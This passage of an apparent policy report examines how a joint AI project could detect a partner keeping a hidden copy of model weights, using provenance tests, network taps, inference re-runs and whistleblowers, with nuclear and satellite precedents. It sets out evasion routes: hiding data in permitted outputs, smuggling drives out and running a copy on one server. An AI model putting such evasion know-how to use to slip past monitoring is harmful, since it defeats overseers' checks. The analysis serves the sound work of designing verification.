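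*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares two models using the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices. This gives four curves per model, one for each matrix, running from the first layer to the last. The test then correlates each curve with the matching curve from the other model. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

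Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Critics had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports for TMTPost. Huawei replied that some of the code followed standard open-source practice and that it had labelled all such components properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, which is lawful under an open licence, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused weights.

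The test's baseline of twelve models is small, and some of them belong to the same families. A correlation's p-value normally tests whether two curves are unrelated, but the paper's own figures show that curves from separately developed models are usually somewhat related. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) later found that the score tends to be high even for models of independent origin. The score still classified 99.6% of the LeaFBench cases correctly in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, although testers have to choose a threshold for it using models whose origins they already know.

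This evidence seems enough to justify an investigation but not a conclusion. Each curve has one number per layer, so the case rests on a few hundred numbers from models with billions of weights. Matching individual units would provide much better evidence for or against descent. Zhang and Goldstein's 2026 revision still lists Pangu among models of unclear origin.

### Solar Open and GLM

A similar accusation in January 2026 was discredited within three days. The South Korean company Upstage was one of five teams in a government programme that required them to train their models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. His evidence was that certain weights in the two models were 96.8% similar, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

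Ko had used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The lists held LayerNorm weights, which set the scale of signals within each layer and are nearly all positive. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first turns the measure into an ordinary correlation, which is −1 for these two lists.

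Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with this correction and with two controls.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3, a known derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Microsoft's Phi, an unrelated model | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar was less similar to GLM than to a model nobody had claimed it was copied from. Sionic AI adds that the compared weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model, too few to settle by themselves whether Solar was copied from GLM.

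Upstage defended itself with its training records instead of waiting for better statistics. Digital Today reports that the company showed its training logs and checkpoints on 2 January at a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, with around 2,000 more watching online. Ko apologised the next day. A partner in a joint project could defend itself the same way if it had kept its records.

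### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

A small team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, on 29 May 2024. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Both teams had built on Meta's Llama 3, so some resemblance would be expected even without copying. The accusation of copying held up because Llama3-V also had an ability that it shouldn't have had.

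According to Sun (2024), the Tsinghua team had trained its model to read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, Chinese texts written on bamboo strips in the Warring States period (475–221 BC). China Daily reported that ModelBest confirmed on 2 June that Llama3-V could read them too. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that ModelBest had only recently developed this ability and that Llama3-V made the same mistakes as the Tsinghua model.

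According to an account on the site BestHub, the two models gave identical answers for 87% of 1,000 images of the slips. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 that both got wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 46. Both models were right on 752 images, so they must have given the same wrong answer on roughly 118 others. Some of the shared errors could come from images that are hard for any model, but identical wrong answers are much harder to explain that way.

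The developers first said that their work predated MiniCPM and that they had reused only its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Peng reports in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project for AI model* that they then conceded the model was "very similar", apologised and withdrew it. No formal p-value was necessary, because the Llama3-V team could not have obtained the bamboo training from Llama 3 and the shared errors made independent discovery implausible.

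### Telling a copy from a lawful relative

Partners in a joint project would rarely have such a clear case. They may all have any rare data the project collected, such as the bamboo images, along with the training code and staff who worked on the shared model. A model built with these will resemble the shared model even if it was not copied from it, and how much this matters depends on the test.

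| What a partner lawfully reuses | Effect on a weight test | Effect on a query test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Little or none | More agreement, so more false accusations |
| Code and staff's methods | None, unless the random starting weights are the same | Probably some extra agreement |
| A licensed copy of the shared model | Correctly shows descent, but not a breach | Same |

A test can mistake two independently trained models for relatives if they began with the same weights. Training code draws the starting weights from a random number generator, which produces the same numbers again if given the same seed. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models from two seeds and two datasets. Two models looked related if they shared a seed and unrelated if they didn't, regardless of their data. If a partner reuses the project's code without changing the seed, the test could therefore wrongly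 flag its independently trained model as a descendant of the project's model. The agreement should require each partner to choose a new seed and register a hash of its starting weights before training.

Query tests need controls that account for what partners may lawfully share, such as training data. In the example above, the suspect agreed with the shared model on 40% of prompts and with the best control on 33%. If the project trained another control on the same data as the shared model, from a separate random start, and the suspect agreed with it on 39%, the p-value for the comparison would be about 0.32 and the test would no longer support descent. Nikolić and colleagues warn that controls trained on very similar data can also make the test miss a real descendant.

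Such controls are expensive at full size. Even one trained with 1% of the computation would cost $28 million, based on the $2.8 billion projection for 2027, and nobody knows whether its agreement rates would hold for a model a hundred times more expensive. Having every partner keep the kind of records that cleared Upstage would probably be cheaper. A partner could still falsify its records by listing the shared model as an "early checkpoint", but a checkpoint that already performs like a finished model would be suspicious.

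*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that can distinguish descent from training on the same data. Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than early text. Developers shuffle their data at random, so if a suspect model remembers the project's data better the later that data appeared in the project's training run, the suspect probably descends from the shared model. A model trained separately on the same data in a new random order would not show this pattern. The test gives exact p-values using only queries, but it can need a lot of output from the suspect model. The project also has to record the data order, and partners have to avoid reusing the random seed that produced it.

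### Models trained on another's outputs

A partner could distil the shared model into a new one that starts from fresh random weights. Tests that compare the two models' weights should then indicate that they are independent.

Query tests may show more agreement after distillation, but this is hard to distinguish from the ordinary resemblance between separately developed models. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) found that the word frequencies of six leading models nearly all follow the same mathematical curve, with small differences between models. A distilled model sometimes gives the original's name when asked who made it, but this is weak evidence because a model could also learn the name from the many chatbot introductions on the web.

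Inspectors would probably learn more from the partner's training data than from its model. The palimpsestic tests can also check whether text came from the shared model, though the version for existing text is demanding and may require retraining multiple models. If the partner has to keep its training data and hand over a random sample, inspectors can test that sample. They would still need some assurance that the partner trained on the data it showed them.

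## Traces left by moving or running a hidden copy

A hidden copy on a drive in a safe creates no new evidence as long as it stays there. To use the copy, the partner has to get it onto a machine with enough AI chips to run it. Inspectors may then notice the transfer, the machine or the people involved.

### How long a transfer takes

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. The 2 TB model is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so sending it at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

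| Speed | 2 TB (16-bit weights) | 500 GB (4-bit weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | under 3 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

A single link at the edge of a data centre typically runs at 100 Gbit/s, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, the transfer of a hidden copy would finish before anyone could intervene.

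A cap on outgoing traffic would slow the transfer of a hidden copy but would not by itself prevent it. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to verify international agreements about AI development* (2024) explores bandwidth limits, though mainly as a way to control what kind of work a cluster can do. A site that only stores old checkpoints could probably operate behind a 1 Mbit/s cap. A site that serves the public could not, because chatbot services commonly wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. At that size, 1 Mbit/s would carry about 625 tokens per second, enough for some twenty users at once. Even at 1 Mbit/s, a partner that spends three years in the project could send out nearly six copies of the 16-bit model if nobody checked what it was sending.

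### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In the simplest version for optical fibre, the manufacturer fuses two strands of glass so that some of the light crosses into the second strand. Taps are already common outside AI, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses them to record its network traffic.

Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. A device hashes all the data passing in or out and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the host stores the data. The inspectors can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, and the host can't substitute harmless data because the hash wouldn't match. The host also gets a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, so it can confirm that none of its secrets are leaking.

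The device cuts the traffic into blocks without regard to where files begin and end, so its hashes wouldn't match those in a register of model copies, and a model sent out wouldn't set off an alarm. The inspectors have to request some of the blocks and ask what they are. In Cankaya's system overview, the host can label stretches of traffic in advance, for example as answers to users or as a file download, and the inspectors test the labels on random samples. If the host can't produce the data for a hash, the host fails the check outright.

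Suppose a site sends out 10 Gbit/s around the clock, or 108,000 blocks of 1 GB a day, of which the inspectors examine 300 at random. If the partner sends out the 2 TB model in one day, the chance that at least one of its 2,000 blocks is in the sample is 99.6%. For the 500 GB version it is 75%. Sending the model more slowly doesn't lower the chance of detection. Over 185 days, the 2 TB model would make up only 0.01% of the traffic, but the inspectors would examine 55,500 blocks in that time, so their chance of finding part of it would still be 99.6%.

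These odds assume that inspectors can recognise weights. Encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data, so Cankaya and colleagues would have the host store its encryption keys along with the traffic. A sensible rule would be to fail the check if the host can't both decrypt and explain a block. A partner could also hide data inside outputs that it is allowed to send, which is the largest remaining gap in the design.

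A joint project could compare the tap records with its register of copies. If the register showed two copies leaving a site in March but the taps recorded a third burst of the same size, the inspectors would know which blocks to request. The host would have to store about 39,000 TB a year in the example above, though Cankaya and colleagues consider the cost negligible next to that of a large data centre.

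Nobody seems to have built the complete device yet. The researchers tested a software simulation that handled about 39 Mbit/s, far below the speed of a real link. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, and say others have built some of the components to run at 100 Gbit/s.

### Carrying the weights out

The taps don't record weights that someone carries out of the building. Writing the 2 TB model to a portable drive at 1 GB per second takes 33 minutes. If walking the drive to a car outside the perimeter then takes ten minutes, the walk moves data at an average of 27 Gbit/s.

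Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is physically monitoring the site, but don't specify how. The system overview calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, of everyone who enters or leaves the data centre, and of which devices they touch while inside. Watching the devices is probably more important than searching people at the exit. The 4-bit model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so it is easier to notice a technician plugging something into a storage server than to find a card hidden in a shoe.

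### Re-running a sample of declared work

The partner might run its hidden copy on machines that the inspectors know about and report the work as something else. It would first have to load the model. Cankaya suggests putting taps around groups of a few hundred chips to record any file loaded from outside the group. The inspectors could then check the partner's account of what the chips did.

For each request, the partner records the model, the input and the output. The inspectors pick entries at random, run each input through the model named in the record and compare the new output with the recorded one.

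The odds are the same as for spot checks of a device's memory. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The total number of entries hardly affects these figures, so a large cluster takes about as many checks as a small one.

The comparison is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up billions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. If the inspectors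 have to tolerate small differences, a dishonest partner has some room to deviate from what it declared.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the differences between runs are mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, the weights, the way the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together all stayed the same. Only the number of requests processed together normally changes while a model is serving users, and recording it takes one number per step.

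The inspectors don't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In one test of the model's attention calculations, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would require about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three server processors could do that in a day, but imitating the rounding would raise the number of processors needed to at least thirty.

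Certain software for compressed models adds numbers in a truly random order, so its results can't be reproduced exactly. The experiments only tested running models, not training them, and only on Nvidia chips. A check can also fail because of a hardware fault or a mistake in the recorded settings, so a single mismatch is a reason to question the partner but not enough to accuse them.

Re-running requests also exposes users' data. The system overview therefore proposes re-running them at the host's site on three isolated sets of machines: one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. A result is released only if all three sets agree. Zero-knowledge proofs would make these machines unnecessary, but they are still slow to generate. One system needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model, so 300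 such proofs would take the chip nearly three days.

### Work that the partner doesn't report

Re-running samples can only test what is in the records. If the partner uses the hidden copy without recording it, every recorded entry will pass. To find the unrecorded work, inspectors have to compare the declared work with what the machines could have done.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains how inspectors could in principle show that a cluster isn't running undeclared work. Showing that something doesn't exist is usually hard, but a cluster has a known amount of computing power, so the more of it inspectors can attribute to declared work, the less is left for anything else.

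Power measurements may be too imprecise to reveal a small hidden copy. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how much power the chips draw and checking whether the declared work explains it. But the share of a chip's capacity in use can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task and the software, and power draw is only a rough guide to it. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, a hidden copy running on eight chips uses 0.08% of the total, while an accounting method with a 5% margin of error could miss 500 chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could go undetected within these margins.

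### How much computing a hidden copy needs

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and running it takes about two. Most of the difference in total computation comes from the number of tokens. For example, a project might train a trillion-parameter model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token on 20 trillion tokens, while a typical request would involve 6,000 tokens, including a 600-token answer.

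| Activity | Operations | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | all of it |
| Answering a million requests | 1.2 × 10²¹ | one ten-thousandth |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | one 200,000th |
| Answering one request | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | one ten-billionth |

If the training kept 2,000 chips busy for 90 days, this fine-tuning would take the equivalent of one chip working for about 22 hours. Memory is a bigger constraint. Fine-tuning all the weights requires about 14 TB, which takes at least ten servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. Training a small add-on file requires much less memory.

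The partner needs only one such server to run the 4-bit model. Cankaya and colleagues assume a speed of 2,000 tokens per second per chip in a large, busy cluster. Even at a tenth of that speed, eight chips could generate 230,000 answers a day at 600 tokens each. That is too few for a national chatbot but plenty for an intelligence agency's analysts or a weapons laboratory.

### Why searches for large clusters could miss one server

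Most research on verifying AI agreements is about detecting something much larger than a hidden copy of a model. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Wasil, Reed and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) deals with unauthorised training runs and data centres. Scher and Thiergart also focus on AI development, and Harack and colleagues cover a wide range of agreements but emphasise how states create models. None of these studies is mainly about hidden copies of existing models, so methods that the researchers consider promising may not work as well for finding them.

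| Method | What it looks for | Difficulty with a single server |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Large numbers of chips missing from declared sites | Eight missing chips are easy to overlook or explain |
| Monitoring electricity use | Power that declared activities don't account for | The chips use about as much as four electric kettles |
| Satellite and infrared images | Hidden data centres | The server fits in an ordinary office building |
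| Inspections | Undeclared clusters at suspicious sites | Inspectors need a reason to pick the right building |
| Suppliers' records | Purchases for a hidden data centre | One server is a routine purchase |

Baker and colleagues rate chip tracking as one of the stronger methods. Inspectors would check where randomly sampled chips are and who owns them, though people who own only a few could be exempt. If a partner has 100,000 chips and inspectors check a random sample of 3,000, they have a 95% chance of noticing a problem when 100 chips are missing, but only a 22% chance when eight are. If they do find a chip missing, the partner could say that it broke and was scrapped, which would often be true. The partner might also run the hidden copy on a server it had declared for another purpose.

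Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, inspections for undeclared clusters and supplier records as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They argue that evasion can create evidence. For example, a state that hides a data centre underwater may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and someone at that company could reveal it. A partner running a copy on a single server in a basement wouldn't need a specialist contractor, so there would be no contractor to reveal it.

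Harack and colleagues also think that satellites and spying can reveal only the broad shape of what another state is doing, such as its investments in chips and power. They are more hopeful about agreements to pool resources, which they rate as verifiable today because international institutions usually give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the common resources. A joint AI project is probably closer to their category of resources that one state transfers to another, because a partner can take a copy of the weights home even if the shared data centre stays where it is. For such transfers, they say that the sender must be willing to accept the risk of misuse.

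Baker and colleagues suggest that security features inside chips, or taps on the connections between them, might work even for small deployments. Both could help keep weights encrypted except on approved hardware, an idea they take from Scher and Thiergart. This is essentially attestation, and it doesn't help with a plaintext copy on a server that nobody is monitoring.

A partner's use of the model might also reveal a hidden copy. A ministry that suddenly translates documents much better, or finds software flaws much faster, would attract attention. Baker and colleagues warn that such effects may appear only after the harm is done, and that it may be hard to tell whether they come from an illicit model or a lawful one. A partner with a licensed copy of the same model could especially easily attribute the effects to that copy.

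### Whistleblowers

At least one person has to make the copy, and others may need to install, run or use it. Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people know about them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini.

If each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report within a year is 94% with 287 people and 5% with five. The real chance for five is probably lower, since the partner would choose people it trusts. But the partner must keep the secret for as long as it keeps the copy, and over ten years the five-person figure rises to 39%. It would rise further if the partner started using the copy and had to tell more people.

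Baker and colleagues propose several ways to make reporting more likely. Employees could see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they would know if it was false. In a joint project, the administrator who filled the portable drive could then see that the drive is missing from the register. Inspectors could also meet staff in person at regular intervals, which makes it harder for an employer to cut off potential informants. Requiring everyone to attend would help, because attending wouldn't then identify anyone as a possible informant.

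They also suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and efforts to make whistleblowing more respectable. Anonymity offers little protection when only five people know the secret. An informer in a state programme may also risk prison, and money alone won't remove that risk. A joint project could offer to move informers and their families abroad. Ken Alibek described the Soviet smallpox programme after moving to the United States. Rewards might attract false reports, so the project should pay only for information that inspectors can check, such as the location of a drive or the hash of a file.

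Some of these protections depend on the partner's cooperation. A government can refuse to let inspectors meet its staff, and Baker and colleagues note that even some leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. The partners should therefore agree on inspectors' access to staff before any of them receives the weights. If a partner later blocked the meetings, the others would at least see that it had broken an explicit promise.

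Automation could make violations harder to detect, because AI systems may take over work now done by engineers who could report them. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A partner could remove this behaviour, but the people who did so would become potential witnesses. The training would offer little protection against one administrator copying a file, since that doesn't require an AI system's help.

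### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody intends to report one. Two technicians who have agreed on a story may still differ on who ordered the drives or why a server was offline on 2 April. Inspectors can check the answers against purchase records and access logs. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list of subjects to protect other secrets. They point out better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing them because they could be abused.

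Most employees can honestly say they know nothing about a hidden copy. Interviews are likely to be more productive when inspectors already have a specific discrepancy to ask about and can also speak to former employees.

National intelligence agencies don't need the partner's permission. They can recruit informers, intercept messages or break into computers, and they might learn about even a copy that has never left its safe if someone mentions it in an email. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Members with weaker agencies would have to rely on what the stronger ones chose to tell them. Some members may be uneasy about that in a project founded partly out of fear of depending on the United States.

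Intelligence is also hard to use openly, because an agency may withhold its evidence to protect a source, and the accused partner can then dismiss the claim as political. The evidence can be wrong, too. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous signs. An agency's tip is therefore most useful for choosing which building to inspect, provided the agreement gives inspectors the right to enter.

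## What partners learn and keep without a file

A partner that destroys every copy of the model still employs people who know how to build such a model. They remember the training methods, how the training data was mixed and which experiments failed. This know-how is not an undeclared copy, because it contains no weights and nobody can run it. But it can be very useful to a partner that wants its own model, and the history of shared nuclear and space programmes suggests that the other partners can't get it back.

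### How know-how differs from a copy

Suppose the project tests 30 changes to its training method and 27 of them fail. Each trial run uses 1% of the computation of the final run, so if the final run costs $2.8 billion, the projection for 2027, each trial costs $28 million. A former partner that remembers which changes failed can skip those trials and save $756 million. It still has to pay for a final run, which a partner with a hidden copy avoids.

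Some know-how is in files, such as training code, data sets and laboratory notes. Partners can list these files in a register, but proving their deletion is as hard as it is for weights, and short notes are much easier to take than weights. A 10-kilobyte note with the main settings and the proportions of each kind of data is one fifty-millionth the size of the 500 GB model. If inspectors examine 300 of the 108,000 blocks of traffic that leave a site each day, as in the earlier example, they have a 0.3% chance of examining the block that contains the note, and a researcher could avoid this check by memorising the note instead.

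Partners can't return what their staff remember and can hardly declare it either. Nobody can list everything they learned in three years, and an engineer may avoid a method without recalling that the project once tried it. A partner can at least declare who worked on the project and in which teams. Restricting access to the weights does little to limit what staff learn, since researchers who never open the model file still need to know the methods.

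A former partner that releases a surprisingly good model can claim that its staff rebuilt the model from what they knew, without using a retained copy. If they did, they started from fresh random weights, and comparing the new model's weights with the original's should support the claim.

### Britain and France after the war

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which brought Britain's atomic research into the American Manhattan Project. About two dozen scientists from Britain went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. The agreement barred each government from passing information to third parties without the other's consent, but it did not bar either from building its own bombs. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full cooperation after the war.

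Most members of Congress did not know about these promises when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain. The Act stopped most new information from reaching the British, but they kept what they had already learned. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design team, and Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The bomb used the same basic design as the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki.

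The Americans had kept British scientists out of Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors made the plutonium, so Britain had to work out its own reactor design. Excluding them was the only safeguard that had much effect. The Americans would have learned nothing from a declaration, because they already knew who had worked at Los Alamos, and an inspector would have had nothing to find or confiscate.

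French scientists who had fled the German invasion worked on reactors and plutonium at a joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal. One of them, Bertrand Goldschmidt, had learned plutonium chemistry in Chicago in 1942. In July 1944 he and two colleagues told Charles de Gaulle about the bomb in a conversation of only a few minutes in Ottawa. Several of the group joined France's new atomic energy commission after the war. By the end of 1949 Goldschmidt's team had extracted the first few milligrams of French plutonium, and France tested a bomb in February 1960.

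Neither country hid that its scientists had come home with knowledge. But Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, secretly gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. American codebreakers later found evidence in Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950, several months after the first Soviet test.

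### Khan and the centrifuge designs

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together through a company called Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of joining, without official clearance, and returned many times with his employer's consent. In late 1974, while translating German centrifuge designs, he had 16 days of unsupervised access to them.

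Khan also took classified reports home. FDO needed some manufacturing reports in English, and Khan offered to have his wife translate them, according to a secret 1979 Dutch government report quoted by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005). On 15 December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. VPRO dates the end of his job to March 1976, presumably because he resigned after leaving. Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978.

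Khan worked for a contractor and was helping a country outside the partnership, so this was theft rather than retention by a partner. The blueprints were also closer to a copied file than to know-how. But the list of suppliers may have been just as useful, since Pakistan could use it to find sellers of parts it couldn't make. Pakistan had started ordering from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, four months before Khan left.

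A Dutch declaration at the time would not have revealed the loss, because the government didn't yet know what Khan had taken. FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, listed the reports the Khans had translated, but that list survives as an appendix to the 1979 investigation. Ordinary checks on visitors and documents at FDO would have been much more likely to stop him.

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started the job because he kept asking about work that wasn't his. Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, later told investigators that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. FDO moved Khan off enrichment work that October. According to Laufer, after Khan left, American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could keep watching him.

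Britain, one of the three partners, heard about this late. In January 1980 the MP Tam Dalyell asked in Parliament why the Dutch had not reported the security breaches until four years after they knew of them (Hansard, 1980). The prime minister replied that a Dutch working party had examined how much Dutch officials had understood of what Khan was doing. A duty to report suspected losses promptly would probably have helped Britain more than any list of documents.

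A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not try again, partly because they could not obtain the documents he had taken. By then his network was preparing to export the technology. It began to supply Iran in the late 1980s, and in 1997 it sent Libya 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more.

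Experts could eventually trace the designs by examining the machines, roughly as testers trace an AI model's ancestry, but by then two more countries had the machines. Laufer traces Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, to a German design called the G-1. The Dutch Campaign Against Arms Trade's *More advanced Dutch Urenco nuclear technology leaked to Pakistan, Iran and Libya* (2005) disputes this, citing an analysis in the trade journal *Nuclear Fuel*. Features of the P-1, including a rotor tube in four segments, resembled those of a newer Dutch machine, the 4-M. The secret report of 1979 had already recorded that Khan worked on the 4-M, but the Dutch government kept this from parliament, according to VPRO.

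### Machines that the operator may not inspect

Urenco's partners later separated the people who run centrifuges from the people who know how the machines work. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), controls the classified designs. Urenco and a French company own ETC equally, but in principle their enrichment plants are "black boxes" whose operators have no access to the technology inside.

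The Treaty of Washington (1992) extended this arrangement to the United States by allowing a Urenco plant in New Mexico, and the Treaty of Cardiff (2005) extended it to France. The four governments in the Cardiff treaty must ensure that ETC's owners receive no classified information beyond what they need to run their plants safely.

Some people do learn part of what is inside the boxes. American regulators wanted evidence that the New Mexico plant was safe, so ETC shared some of the design with a few people at the regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary. People who assemble the centrifuges also have to know something about them. A joint AI project would face similar requests from safety evaluators and repair staff, and could likewise handle them by naming each person who gets access and limiting what each one sees.

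Attested hardware works much like a black box for a model, since the host runs the model without seeing its weights. FDO helped develop centrifuges, and developers have to see the designs. If FDO had only operated the centrifuges, a black box would probably have stopped Khan. The method therefore suits a partner that hosts a finished model much better than one whose researchers help to train it.

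Black boxes also can't settle what a partner is entitled to do with the technology. On 29 June 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence, which in practice means for submarines. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the Treaty of Almelo bars members from exploiting the centrifuge process commercially outside the partnership but does not explicitly limit non-commercial use. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence when the partners founded Urenco. It is unclear whether anyone wrote that reservation down at the time.

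Britain made this request openly, so there was nothing for inspectors to detect. The other partners have some influence, because Britain would get its centrifuges from ETC and they could use their shares in the company to block the supply. The International Panel on Fissile Materials expects them to agree. An AI project should settle such questions in its founding agreement, including whether a member may use the methods for military models.

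### Galileo and BeiDou

Galileo is Europe's satellite navigation system, a civilian counterpart to GPS. China joined the programme under an agreement signed on 30 October 2003 and was to contribute at least €230 million, according to *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*. The agreement, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), excluded the encrypted government service, the system's security features and classified information. China would have needed a separate agreement for any of these.

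The agreement also required China to seek permission before exporting certain sensitive items to other countries. Apart from general rules on intellectual property and export controls, it didn't restrict what China could do at home with what it learned, even though the preamble acknowledged that China already had its own navigation programme, BeiDou. Either side could end the agreement with three months' notice, and no clause required a departing partner to return anything.

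In 2006 Chinese officials told the Europeans that BeiDou, also called Compass, would grow from three satellites into a global system. In June of that year, SpaceNews reported that European governments were close to agreeing to keep China off the body that would own Galileo. China had ordered 18 to 20 atomic clocks from Temex, the Swiss company that was making Galileo's clocks. A navigation satellite needs an extremely accurate clock because a receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive. A clock error of a millionth of a second shifts the measured distance by about 300 metres.

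Temex's chief executive told SpaceNews that the clocks China bought were rubidium clocks of the company's own design, about a third as accurate as the rubidium clocks on Galileo. Dinerman, in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, wrote that China had apparently bought hydrogen masers, the more accurate of Galileo's two types of clock. The chief executive's account is more credible because he was describing his own contract. The masers belonged to the European Space Agency, which had paid for their development, and Temex could not export them without the agency's approval. The chief executive's account suggests that this safeguard worked.

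The cooperation ended in 2010 after a series of disputes. Three years later, the Reuters story *In satellite tech race, China hitched a ride from Europe* claimed that the know-how for BeiDou had come from the Galileo partnership. It cited diplomatic cables, technical journals and interviews with European researchers.

Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski (2014) are more cautious. In *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*, they agree that foreign clock technology mattered. The first satellite of the second generation reportedly carried only Chinese clocks and had timing problems, and later satellites used Swiss clocks as backups. But they found no evidence that Chinese manufacturers had tried to reverse-engineer the Swiss clocks, though they couldn't rule it out. They also found that starting later than the United States had done little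 or nothing to speed up China's program.

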